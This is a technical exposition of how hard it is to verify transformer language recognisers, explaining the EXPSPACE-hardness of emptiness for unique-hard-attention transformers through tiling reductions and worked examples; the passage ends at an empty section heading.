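# The computational complexity of verifying transformers

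## What is being verified, and how difficulty is measured

Verifying a neural network means proving that it has a stated property on every possible input. Transformers are the networks behind most large language models. They take a sequence of symbols, turn each symbol into a list of numbers, and then repeatedly update each position's numbers using information from other positions, a step called attention. Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its instances. Here the instance is a transformer, written out in full, and the problem is to decide whether the property holds. For some kinds of transformer, this takes exponential memory in the worst case, and for others no algorithm can do it. Which case applies depends on details that ordinary descriptions of transformers leave out, such as how the model breaks ties and how many bits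 it stores per number.

### From "never" to a question about every input

Suppose a company wants to know that its model never outputs the symbol that deletes a customer's files. Testers can disprove this by finding one prompt that produces the symbol, but they can't prove it by testing because there are too many prompts to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten symbols, and infinitely many prompts if their length is unlimited.

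A proof also needs an exact definition of the property being proved. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that this excludes a lot. It is extraordinarily hard to define exactly when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably no longer need the network. Other properties can be defined exactly, for instance that small changes to an image never change its label.

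Whether a model outputs the deletion symbol can be defined exactly. A language model scores every symbol in its vocabulary as a possible next symbol and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. We can therefore treat the model as a recogniser, a device that reads a word and accepts or rejects it. (A word is any finite sequence of symbols, so a whole prompt counts as one word.) The model accepts a prompt if the deletion symbol scores highest and rejects it otherwise. The set of accepted words is the recogniser's language, and the company wants this language to be empty.

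The recogniser makes a single pass over its word. A model that writes text and reads its own output back is more powerful. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) leaves out encoder-decoder transformers, which work this way, because their power makes almost every verification question undecidable. Hardness results for the single-pass model also apply to encoder-decoder transformers, since they contain it as a special case.

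### One pass through a transformer

The pass begins with an embedding, a table that gives each symbol a vector of numbers. An attention layer then updates every position. To update a position, it computes a query $q$ from that position's vector, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each position $i$. The dot product $q \cdot k_i$ is the score of position $i$. A weight function converts the scores into weights $p_i$, and the output for the position being updated is $\sum_i p_i v_i$. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Its only nonlinear part is usually $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. The transformer repeats these two steps over several layers. Finally, the recogniser takes the dot product of the vector at the last position with a fixed acceptance vector and accepts if the result is positive.

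Papers differ in minor details of how they define a transformer. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) lets each position combine its own vector with the whole vector of the position it attends to. Sälzer and colleagues treat an input as accepted when the output equals 1, and they observe that using a threshold instead would change none of their results.

The weight function matters far more, as a small example shows. The word is *abc*, and the embedding is $a \mapsto (1, 8)$, $b \mapsto (0, 2)$, $c \mapsto (1, 0)$. The query and the key are both the first coordinate, and the value is the second. The last position holds $c$, so its query is 1. The scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are therefore 1, 0 and 1, and $a$ and $c$ tie for the top score. Unique hard attention reads from only one of them, the leftmost or the rightmost depending on the model. Average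 hard attention averages over all the top scorers. Softmax attention, which deployed models use, gives every position a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, here $e/(2e+1) \approx 0.42$ for $a$ and $c$ and $1/(2e+1) \approx 0.16$ for $b$. The recogniser then subtracts 3.8 and accepts if the result is positive.

| Attention | Weights on *a*, *b*, *c* | Number read | Verdict on *abc* |
|---|---|---|---|
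| Unique hard, leftmost | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | accept |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | reject |
| Average hard | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 4 | accept |
| Softmax | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 3.69 | reject |

Every row uses the same embedding, queries, keys, values and word, but the verdict changes from one row to the next. If all scores were ten times larger, softmax would give 3.99995 and the transformer would accept the word, because large gaps between scores bring softmax closer to average hard attention.

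A UHAT is a transformer whose attention layers all use unique hard attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues treat UHATs as a simple abstraction of real models. They cite earlier work by Jerad and others showing that bounds on what UHATs can express imply corresponding bounds for softmax transformers with fixed precision. Those bounds concern which languages a model can recognise, not how hard it is to verify, so softmax transformers need their own verification results.

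### Masks, positions and bits

A mask restricts which positions each position can attend to. Under strict future masking, a position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. The first position therefore has nothing to attend to and receives a zero vector. In the example, $c$ would attend only to $a$ and $b$, with scores 1 and 0. Both kinds of hard attention would return 8 and softmax about 6.39, and all three would accept. Bollig defines masked attention so that a position also attends to itself. Under strict past masking, a position attends only to later positions.

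A transformer can register the order of symbols through masks or through a positional encoding, which adds numbers to each symbol's embedding that depend on its position. Without either, softmax attention at the last position returns the same value, 3.69, for *abc* and *bac*. Some encodings repeat with a period $p$, so positions 1 and $p+1$ get the same encoding. Others contain the position $i$ itself, and even the sum $0 + 1 + \dots + i$, so they grow without limit. The UHATs defined by Bergsträßer and colleagues have no positional encoding and use only masks and tie-breaking.

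Models also differ in numerical precision. Fixed-width arithmetic, which real hardware uses, stores each number in $b$ bits regardless of input length, so it can represent only $2^b$ different numbers. A result that is too large either stays at the maximum or wraps around. The same happens to the position counter in positional encodings, and once it overflows, the model can no longer tell all positions apart. Growing precision means either exact arithmetic or a number of bits that increases with the input length $n$. Log precision is the kind of growing precision that uses on the order of $\log n$ bits.

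Researchers study growing precision because averaging uses it. If one position out of $n$ carries a 1 and the others carry 0, the average is $1/n$, and a model needs about $\log n$ bits to tell $1/n$ from $1/(n+1)$. This average in effect measures the input's length. Unique hard attention copies a single vector instead of averaging, so its numbers stay short even when the weights are arbitrary fractions. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, so claims about fixed precision assume a fixed order.

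### The questions, and how a property becomes one of them

Non-emptiness, which many papers call satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one word. Emptiness is the complementary problem of deciding whether it accepts none. Universality is the problem of deciding whether it accepts every word, which is equivalent to emptiness with accept and reject swapped. Equivalence is the problem of deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same words, which an engineer might want to know after compressing a model. It is at least as hard as emptiness, because testing a transformer for emptiness amounts to comparing it with one that accepts nothing.

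Many verification questions can be posed as emptiness questions, because "every accepted input satisfies $P$" is equivalent to "no input is both accepted and in violation of $P$". Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a model that should accept a text only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. (These are keys and values in the text, as in a settings file, not the keys and values of attention.) The property fails exactly when the model accepts some text containing a key that is not immediately followed by a value.

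For a UHAT, this check can be built into the model. The embedding gets two extra coordinates, one that is 1 on keys and one that is 1 on values. An extra first layer gives all positions the same score, applies strict future masking and breaks ties to the right, so each position reads the one just before it. A ReLU step then computes $f = \max(0, \text{key before} - \text{value here})$, which is 1 only where a key lacks its value. In the word *name Ann age name Bob*, with keys *name* and *age*, the fourth position gets $f = 1$ because *age* stands before it and *name* is not a value. A second extra layer, without a mask, uses $f$ as the score, so the last position detects any such violation. A word that ends in a key also breaks the rule, and the last position can detect this from its own symbol. The original transformer then runs as before, with the result carried along as a flag, and the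 new model subtracts a very large number from the output unless the flag is set. The new model accepts exactly the words that the original accepts and that break the rule, so the rule holds if and only if the new model's language is empty.

The same method handles explanations. Sälzer and colleagues consider a spam filter and a candidate set of suspicious words, and ask whether the filter rejects every message that contains all of them. It does if no accepted message contains the whole set. The method requires that a transformer of the same kind can detect a violation of the property, and nobody knows how to state what violates "is polite".

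A verifier is a program that answers such questions. It is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one. It is easy to meet just one of these requirements, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Sälzer and colleagues found only incomplete methods in the literature on verifying safety properties of transformers, so a property that one of these methods fails to certify may still be true. The theorems on hardness and undecidability concern automatic verifiers that are both sound and complete.

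### Decidability and the complexity classes

A problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. A search can confirm non-emptiness whenever it holds by running the transformer on all words in order of length and stopping at the first one it accepts. If the transformer accepts no word, the search runs forever. So where non-emptiness is undecidable, no procedure can certify every transformer whose language is empty.

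The difficulty of a decidable problem is measured by the computing resources needed to solve it, as a function of the size of the instance. Here, size means the number of bits in the transformer's description, not the length of the word it reads. Running a transformer on one given word is fast, but verification is difficult because of the number and length of the words that might matter.

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem $A$ to problem $B$ is a fast translation that turns every instance of $A$ into an instance of $B$ with the same answer, so a fast way to solve $B$ also gives a fast way to solve $A$. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. Hardness describes a problem as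 a whole, and a hard problem can have many easy instances.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, within some fixed power of the instance size. NP asks for less: when the answer is yes, there has to be a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount and leaves time open. EXP, NEXPTIME (NEXP in some papers) and EXPSPACE repeat these three ideas with exponential bounds in place of polynomial ones. They form a chain:

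$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXPTIME} \subseteq \mathrm{EXPSPACE}$$

NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try all certificates one after another in the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has roughly $2^m$ configurations, and a machine that repeats a configuration never halts. With exponential memory, even at $n = 10$, a machine has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bits and can go through about $10^{308}$ configurations before repeating one.

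No one has proved that any two neighbours in this chain differ, though most researchers believe they all do. Mathematicians have proved, in the hierarchy theorems, that two classes differ when one allows exponentially more of the same resource than the other, so P differs from EXP, NP from NEXPTIME, and PSPACE from EXPSPACE. The proofs build a machine that uses the larger allowance to simulate every machine with the smaller one and then gives the opposite answer.

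The hardness results differ in whether they depend on unproved assumptions. An NP-complete problem is intractable only if P and NP differ. Without any such assumption, a NEXPTIME-hard problem lies outside NP, and therefore outside P, and an EXPSPACE-complete problem lies outside PSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that, under standard conjectures, no algorithm solves an EXPSPACE-complete problem in less than doubly exponential time.

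NP guarantees short certificates only for yes-answers, which matters for safety. If a transformer accepts a short forbidden word, that word is a certificate of non-emptiness. Emptiness is the answer the company hopes for, but it has no obvious short certificate, since the evidence would have to cover every word. Problems whose no-answers have short certificates form the class co-NP. Whether NP equals co-NP is open, as is whether NEXPTIME equals co-NEXPTIME.

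When EXPSPACE is the right class, emptiness and non-emptiness are equally hard. The definition of EXPSPACE involves no certificates, so an algorithm that computes the answer within its memory limit can just as well report the opposite. Allowing the algorithm to guess doesn't enlarge the class. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an algorithm without guesses can do the same work with at most the square of the memory, and the square of an exponential is still an exponential.

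### Tilings

Most hardness proofs for transformers start from a tiling puzzle. A tile is a square with a label on each edge. There are finitely many tile types, with an unlimited supply of each, and the task is to fill a grid so that touching edges have the same label. A filled grid can be a complete record of a computation.

The computer is a Turing machine, a row of memory cells with a head that sits on one cell at a time and follows a finite table of rules. *Complex Tilings* describes a construction in which each horizontal line of the tiling represents the machine's memory at one moment, with time running upwards. Tiles can enforce the machine's rules because what happens to a cell depends only on that cell and its neighbours.

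Four tile types can encode a machine whose only rule is to write 1 and move right when it is in state $q$ on a 0. The first tile has $q0$ on its lower edge (the head is here, on a 0), 1 on its upper edge, and $q$ on its right edge, because the head leaves to the right. The second has $q$ on its left edge to receive the head, 0 on its lower edge, and $q0$ on its upper edge. The last two copy an undisturbed 0 or 1 from the lower edge to the upper edge. All other side edges are blank. If the bottom line is $q0, 0, 0$, the only way to fill the row above it produces the line $1, q0, 0$, and the row after that produces $1, 1, q0$. The head cannot vanish between tiles, because a right edge with $q$ fits only the tile with $q$ on its left edge.

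The puzzle must also constrain how the tiling starts or ends. Otherwise a grid made only of copying tiles, which records no computation, would count as a solution. Typical constraints fix the labels on the border or require a particular final tile.

The width of the grid is then the machine's memory and the height its running time, so the shape of the grid determines the complexity class:

- If the width is polynomial and the height free, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete. Schwarzentruber (2019), in *The Complexity of Tiling Problems*, proves this and also the next case. An algorithm guesses the grid row by row and has to remember only the previous row.
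- If the width is exponential and the height free, the puzzle is EXPSPACE-complete, and the same algorithm works with longer rows.
- For a square of side $n$, everything depends on how the instance states $n$. In unary notation, a million takes a million strokes, and the puzzle is NP-complete. In binary a million takes 20 digits, the grid has $10^{12}$ cells, and the puzzle is NEXPTIME-complete.
- If the instance sets no limit on the size of the grid at all, the puzzle is undecidable.

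Sälzer and colleagues use triangles instead of squares. This doesn't change any of these classes, because a head that starts at the left end can touch at most $i$ cells in $i$ steps.

A filled grid can be written out tile by tile as a word, which a transformer can take as input. Given a puzzle, the proofs construct a transformer that accepts exactly the words that encode correct solutions. That transformer accepts some word if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so deciding non-emptiness is at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. How large a grid a transformer can check depends on its attention, positional information and arithmetic.

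The table lists the main cases for non-emptiness. The result in the EXPSPACE row also holds for emptiness and equivalence. In the NP row, emptiness is co-NP-complete. Sälzer and colleagues use average hard attention in all their hardness proofs and leave open whether the results hold with softmax alone.

| Attention | Precision | Input length | Non-emptiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | fixed, or arbitrary fractions as weights | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
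| Unique hard, only strict future masking with leftmost ties | same | unlimited | in NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax or average hard, periodic positional encoding | fixed | unlimited | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Softmax or average hard, any positional encoding | fixed | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Average hard, unbounded positional encoding | exact or log | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
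| Average hard or softmax, no positional encoding | finite but unbounded | unlimited | undecidable | later work cited by Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Average hard, unbounded positional encoding | exact | at most $n$, in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Average hard, unbounded positional encoding | exact | at most $n$, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |

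## Unique hard attention: why emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard

Emptiness is EXPSPACE-hard for UHATs because a small UHAT can check an exponentially wide tiling. Bergsträßer and colleagues turn any tiling puzzle with $2^N$ columns and any number of rows into a UHAT that accepts exactly the correct solutions, written as words. Deciding non-emptiness is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and deciding emptiness is equally hard.

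Bergsträßer and colleagues released the proof as a preprint in October 2025, presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 and revised it that May. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of the conference's two outstanding papers. The committee chose it "notwithstanding critiques", mainly for its message about succinctness, meaning how briefly a transformer can describe a language compared with other kinds of model. Verification is hard as a result of this succinctness, because a very short description of a complicated language is hard to analyse.

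The translation from puzzle to UHAT has to run in polynomial time, so the UHAT must have polynomial size. This rules out the easy design with one layer for every column, because writing down exponentially many layers would take exponential time.

### Attention as a Boolean program

Setting a transformer's weights by hand is tedious, so the proof uses a programming language instead. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, introduced B-RASP, a small language with the same expressive power as UHATs. Its only data type is the Boolean vector, with a 0 or 1 for each position of the input word. For each symbol $\sigma$ in the alphabet, a program starts with a vector $Q_\sigma$ that has a 1 exactly where $\sigma$ occurs. Each line then computes one new vector from the earlier ones.

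A position-wise line combines entries at the same position using *and*, *or* and *not*. An attention line brings in information from another position:

$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\,M(i,j),\; S(i,j)\,]\;\; V(i,j) \,:\, D(i)$$

It has four parts:

- The mask $M(i,j)$ determines which positions $j$ are in view from position $i$. The choices are all positions, only earlier ones ($j < i$, strict future masking) or only later ones ($j > i$, strict past masking).
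- The score predicate $S(i,j)$ is a true-or-false condition on the positions in view, built from entries at $i$ and $j$. The symbol $\blacktriangleright$ selects the rightmost position that satisfies it, and $\blacktriangleleft$ selects the leftmost.
- The value predicate $V(i,j)$ computes the result from the entries at $i$ and at the selected position $j$.
- The default $D(i)$ supplies the result when no position in view satisfies the score predicate.

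The program accepts a word if a designated output vector has a 1 at the last position.

For example, the line $\blacktriangleright_j [j < i, 1]\; Q_a(j) : 0$ tests whether the previous symbol is an *a*. Its score predicate is always true, so attention selects the rightmost position before $i$, which is $i-1$. On the word *bab*, the line outputs 0, 0, 1. The first 0 is the default value, used because the first position has no predecessor.

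A more selective score predicate can skip over symbols. Yang and colleagues write a program for associative recall, a task that researchers study in connection with in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. The input alternates letters and digits. At each digit, the program takes the letter just before it, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that letter, and returns the digit that followed. In *a3b2b1a2*, the last digit follows an *a*, and the previous *a* was followed by 3, so the program returns 3. The tiling proof uses this lookup with a column number in place of the letter.

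Attention can also test whether a condition $G$ holds at every position:

$$A(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\,j < i,\; \neg G(j)\,]\;\; 0 \,:\, G(i)$$

At the last position, this line searches for an earlier position where $G$ fails. The result is 0 if there is one, and otherwise the default applies and gives the value of $G$ at the last position. A single line can therefore check whether $G$ holds at every position of a word of any length.

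### Counting along one row

Bergsträßer and colleagues introduce the method with a single row. Their example program accepts words of the form

$$0000\,a_1\,\#\;\,0001\,a_2\,\#\;\,0010\,a_3\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\,\#$$

where each $a_i$ is *a*, *b* or *c*, and a fixed list says which letters may stand next to each other. Each cell consists of a four-bit number, a letter and a separator. No accepted word has fewer than 16 cells, or 96 symbols, because the numbers have to run from 0000 to 1111.

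To check the numbers, the program compares the number before each separator with the number before the previous separator. It first has to make each number's bits available at the separator that follows it. Let $C_1(i)$ be the nearest bit to the left of position $i$, and let $C_k(i)$ be the $k$-th nearest. An attention line computes $C_1$ by attending to the latest earlier bit. For each $k > 1$, another line computes $C_k$ by attending to the same position and copying its value of $C_{k-1}$. At a separator, $C_1$ is the last bit of the cell's number and $C_N$ is the first.

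Adding 1 to a binary number turns the run of 1s at its right end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the rest alone, as in $1011 + 1 = 1100$. The value predicate states this for separator $i$ and the previous separator $j$, with one case for each place $k$ where the 0 can turn into a 1:

$$\bigvee_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\neg C_k(j)\wedge C_k(i)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r<k}\big(C_r(j)\wedge\neg C_r(i)\big)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r>k}\big(C_r(i)\leftrightarrow C_r(j)\big)\Big)$$

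There are $N$ cases with $N$ comparisons each. For $N = 30$, that is 900 comparisons, and the formula accepts only words with more than a billion cells. The program only checks each step from one number to the next, without storing a list of the numbers. Attention applies the same check at every separator.

Recording a whole computation takes many such rows, and the program then also has to compare each cell with the one below it.

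### The puzzle with $2^N$ columns

An instance of the puzzle consists of a number $N$ in unary notation, a finite set $T$ of tile types and one designated tile $t_{\text{fin}}$. The labels on the tiles' edges are whole numbers. The question is whether there is some number of rows $M$ for which tiles from $T$ can fill a grid of $2^N$ columns and $M$ rows so that:

1. the tile in the last column of the top row is $t_{\text{fin}}$;
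2. every edge on the outer border of the grid has the label 0;
3. touching edges have the same label, both within a row and between rows.

The instance sets the width but not the height, so this is the EXPSPACE-complete kind of puzzle. *The Complexity of Tiling Problems* uses a version with a fixed starting tile in the top left corner, but swapping the left and right labels of every tile turns one version into the other. The top row then holds the machine's first step, so listing the rows from the bottom up gives the computation backwards. The reversal doesn't matter, because the problem is only to decide whether a correct grid exists.

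When a Turing machine is translated into tiles, the border must be 0 all the way round, so the machine erases its memory before it accepts. The tiles must also never create a head where there was none. If the machine could enter state $q$ by moving left and also by moving right, one tile would receive $q$ through its right edge and another through its left edge. Placed side by side, these tiles would match and create two heads. The construction therefore splits the machine's states into two groups and makes the machine alternate between them. The machine can enter states in one group only by moving right or staying put, and states in the other only by moving left or staying put.

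### Five checks on a word

We encode a filled grid as a word by listing its cells row by row, from the bottom up. Each cell becomes its $N$-bit column number, followed by its tile and the separator $\#$. In each row, the column numbers run from $N$ zeros to $N$ ones. A grid with $M$ rows becomes a word of $M \cdot 2^N \cdot (N+2)$ symbols.

Most of the program's computation happens at the separators. At each separator, the entries $C_1, \dots, C_N$ hold its cell's number. For each tile type $t$, another vector $B_t$ records whether the last tile before a position is $t$, so the entries at each separator also identify its cell's tile. The five checks compare these entries.

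The first check is that the word is a sequence of complete cells. Every separator must come right after a tile, and every tile right after $N$ bits, which must follow a separator or start the word. Chains of "previous symbol" lines test these conditions. The word must also end in a separator.

The program next checks the column numbers. The first cell must have the number 0, and every later number must either be one more than the number before it, or be 0 when the number before it was all ones. The formula Bergsträßer and colleagues give for this check joins "incremented" and "wrapped to zero" with *and*, but it should use *or*. No cell can satisfy both conditions, because an incremented number contains a 1 and a wrapped one contains none, so the program as printed would reject every word. Correcting the formula doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

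The third check applies only at the last position, which must be a separator whose cell contains $t_{\text{fin}}$ and whose number is all ones. Together with the counter check, this guarantees that every row, including the top one, has all $2^N$ cells.

The program must also check that the border edges are 0. A cell numbered 0 must have 0 on its left edge, and a cell numbered with all ones must have 0 on its right edge. A cell is in the bottom row exactly when no earlier cell has the same number, and in that case its lower edge must be 0. The top row is harder to check because there is no direct way to tell from a cell that no row follows it, so the program checks the row from the last position. From there, it attends to the latest earlier separator whose cell either has an upper edge different from 0 or has the number 0. If that cell's upper edge is 0, it is the first cell of the top row,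 and every cell between it and the last cell also has 0 on its upper edge. The last cell's own upper edge must be 0 too.

The final check is that neighbouring tiles in a row match. Each separator attends to the previous separator and compares its own tile's left edge with the previous tile's right edge. Cells numbered 0 skip this check because the previous cell belongs to the row below.

Comparing a cell with the one directly below it is the decisive step. That cell stands $2^N(N+2)$ symbols earlier in the word, which is about 23 million symbols for $N = 20$. A device that read the word once from left to right would have to remember a whole row of tiles. The attention line uses the column number as an address instead:

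$$\blacktriangleright_j\,\Big[\,j < i,\;\; Q_\#(j)\wedge\bigwedge_{k=1}^{N}\big(C_k(i)\leftrightarrow C_k(j)\big)\Big]\;\;\text{“lower edge at } i \text{ = upper edge at } j\text{”} \,:\, 1$$

Every earlier row contains one cell with the same number. The mask removes the cell itself and all later rows, so the operator $\blacktriangleright$ selects the latest remaining match, which is in the row immediately below. The same line would compare every cell with the top row if there were no mask, and would compare every cell with the bottom row if $\blacktriangleleft$ replaced $\blacktriangleright$.

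### An example with four columns and two rows

Take $N = 2$, with the following five tiles and $t_{\text{fin}} = d$:

| Tile | Left | Up | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| *c* | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

One solution has *a b c a* in the bottom row and *d e d d* in the top row. As a word, with spaces added only to make it readable, it is

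`00a# 01b# 10c# 11a# 00d# 01e# 10d# 11d#`

The word has 32 symbols, and the separators stand at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32. From each of them, the program attends to two earlier separators:

| Separator | Its cell | Previous separator | Latest earlier separator with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 00*a* | none | none |
| 8 | 01*b* | 4 | none |
| 12 | 10*c* | 8 | none |
| 16 | 11*a* | 12 | none |
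| 20 | 00*d* | 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 01*e* | 20 | 8 |
| 28 | 10*d* | 24 | 12 |
| 32 | 11*d* | 28 | 16 |

The counter check and the comparison within rows use the third column of the table. The comparison between rows and the test for the bottom row use the fourth column.

At position 24, the shape check attends to position 23 and finds a tile. The tile's shape check goes back through the bits at positions 22 and 21 to the separator at position 20. The counter check attends to position 20 and compares 00 with 01, and the check passes. The comparison within the row also uses position 20, and the right edge of *d* and the left edge of *e* are both 0. The program attends to position 8 for the comparison between rows, and the upper edge of *b* and the lower edge of *e* are both 8. Since position 8 exists, the cell is not in the bottom row and its lower edge need not be 0.

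At position 20 the number goes from 11 back to 00, which the counter check allows. The left edge of the new cell is 0, as required.

The program runs the remaining tests at the last position, 32. The cell there has the number 11 and the tile *d*, as the third check requires. To check the upper border, the program searches back past positions 28 and 24, whose cells have upper edges of 0 and numbers other than 00. It stops at position 20 because the number there is 00, and the upper edge is also 0. Finally, the program searches from position 32 for any earlier position where a check failed, finds none, and accepts.

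If we replace the *e* at position 23 with a *d*, the word still has the right shape, the column numbers are still correct, and every comparison within a row still succeeds. Only the comparison between positions 24 and 8 fails, because *b* has 8 on its upper edge and *d* has 7 on its lower edge. The program finds this failure from position 32 and rejects the word.

Tie-breaking matters only from the third row on, because a cell in the second row has only one match. In a third row, the separator for column 01 would be at position 40, and both position 8 and position 24 would match it. Rightmost tie-breaking selects position 24, the cell directly below. Leftmost tie-breaking would select position 8, so the transformer would not compare the third row with the second.

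### From the program to a UHAT

The program accepts some word if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the program into a UHAT in which each position's vector has one coordinate for each of the program's Boolean vectors. The embedding supplies the initial vectors $Q_\sigma$. Every later line of the program adds a coordinate and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

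Position-wise lines need only simple arithmetic. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then *not* $x$ is $1 - x$, and *x and y* is $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, which a ReLU layer can compute. *Or* can be built from these two operations.

Attention lines are harder, because a UHAT has no true-or-false condition for choosing a position. It has a number for each position and takes the highest. Suppose that the score predicate requires position $j$ to satisfy a condition $S(j)$ and to agree with position $i$ on a set $K$ of entries. The UHAT uses the score

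$$\sum_{k\in K}\Big(P_k(i)P_k(j) + \big(1-P_k(i)\big)\big(1-P_k(j)\big)\Big) \;-\; \big(1 - S(j)\big)$$

Each term of the sum is 1 if the two entries agree and 0 if they differ, so the sum counts the matching bits. The last part subtracts 1 from any position that fails $S$. A position reaches the maximum $|K|$ only if all its bits match and it satisfies $S$. If several positions reach it, the UHAT's tie-breaking picks the rightmost one.

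The score is also a dot product, as attention requires. The query at $i$ lists each $P_k(i)$ and each $1 - P_k(i)$, followed by a 1. The key at $j$ lists each $P_k(j)$ and each $1 - P_k(j)$, followed by $S(j) - 1$.

The example shows why the penalty is needed. For the comparison between rows at position 24, $K$ contains the two bits of the column number, and $S$ is the condition that position $j$ is a separator. Position 8 matches both bits and scores 2, positions 4, 16 and 20 match one bit each and score 1, and position 12 scores 0. But the entries $C_1$ and $C_2$ exist at every position, not only at separators. The tile at position 23 has the same two bits to its left as the separator at position 24, so it also matches both. Without the penalty, position 23 would tie with position 8, and the line would select it because it is further to the right. Position 23 is not a separator, so the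 line would return its default of 1, and the UHAT would never compare the cell with the one below it. The penalty lowers the score of position 23 to 1, so the line selects position 8.

Attention selects a highest-scoring position in view even if none satisfies the score predicate. The UHAT therefore copies the selected position's coordinates and tests whether that position satisfies $S$ and agrees on every entry in $K$. If so, the UHAT computes the value predicate from the current position's coordinates and the copied ones. Otherwise, it uses the default. At the first position, strict future masking leaves nothing in view, so the copied vector is all zeros. If the vectors include $S$ as a coordinate, the copied zero makes the test fail, and the UHAT uses the default.

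This translation works only for score predicates of the form just described, and the restriction keeps the UHAT small. A general B-RASP score predicate can be any formula over the entries at $i$ and $j$, and such a formula need not correspond to any short dot product. Yang and colleagues show how to rewrite every score predicate so that it depends on $j$ alone, but the program may become exponentially longer. That is fine for studying which languages these models can recognise, but not for a hardness proof, where the reduction must run in polynomial time. The tiling program doesn't need this rewriting because its score predicates test only a condition on $j$ and the equality of two binary numbers.

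The longest parts of the program are the increment formula, with about $N^2$ comparisons, and the comparisons of edges, with at most $|T|^2$ pairs of tiles each. Each line of the program needs a number of UHAT layers proportional to its length, and each layer has a polynomial number of coordinates. Describing all the UHAT's coordinates therefore takes polynomial space. Going from $N = 20$ to $N = 21$ doubles the number of columns, from about one million to about two million, but adds only 41 comparisons to the increment formula.

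### How simple the transformer can be

The UHATs in this proof are very restricted, and any more general type inherits the hardness.

The construction uses only integers. All stored coordinates are 0 or 1, apart from an occasional $-1$ just before a ReLU step, and the scores lie between $-1$ and $N$. For $N = 1000$, eleven bits per number are enough, however long the input is. Bergsträßer and colleagues state their lower bounds for integers of fixed precision, so limiting a UHAT to a fixed number of bits doesn't make it easier to verify in the worst case.

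They also need no positional encoding, because the column numbers are part of the input word and the UHAT only checks that these numbers are correct. By contrast, the NEXPTIME-hardness result that Sälzer and colleagues proved earlier is for fixed-precision transformers, which mix soft and hard attention and may use arbitrary fixed-precision positional encodings.

Finally, non-emptiness remains EXPSPACE-hard even if every layer of the UHAT uses strict future masking and rightmost tie-breaking, because every attention line in the program has this form and the translation preserves it. By symmetry, the same holds if every layer uses strict past masking and leftmost tie-breaking. Yang and colleagues proved that future masking with rightmost tie-breaking is enough to recognise every language that any UHAT can recognise.

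The construction depends on the masks being strict. Standard transformers let each position attend to itself as well as to earlier positions. With such a mask, the comparison between rows fails, because the latest separator with the same number is the current one. Yang and colleagues also prove that a UHAT that uses only non-strict masks can't distinguish a word from the same word with a symbol repeated immediately after itself, so it couldn't tell the column number 00 from 000. Using different bit symbols for each place in the number, and marks that alternate from row to row, should solve both problems, though Bergsträßer and colleagues don't work this case out.

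Averaging can't simply replace the tie-breaking either. From the third row on, several earlier cells match on every bit and tie for the highest score. Average hard attention would blend their tiles, so the transformer could no longer make the comparison with the row below. Softmax attention would also give these cells equal weights, so softmax models need separate proofs.

Depth is the only resource the proof uses without limit. The entry $C_N$ depends on a chain of $N$ attention lines, each using the one before it, so the UHAT gets deeper as the puzzle gets wider. The proof therefore doesn't establish EXPSPACE-hardness for UHATs with a fixed maximum depth, such as 50 layers. Such a limit reduces what UHATs can recognise, since Yang and colleagues show that adding a layer always lets future-masked, rightmost UHATs recognise more languages.

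## Unique hard attention: the exponential-space algorithm and the shortest counterexample

EXPSPACE-hardness leaves open whether verifying UHATs is even harder, or undecidable. Bergsträßer and colleagues rule out both with an algorithm that rewrites the UHAT as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing words, and then tests whether any word satisfies the formula. The formula can be exponentially longer than the UHAT's description, but the test needs only polynomial memory in the formula's length, so the whole procedure needs at most exponential memory.

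### Why the numbers stay short

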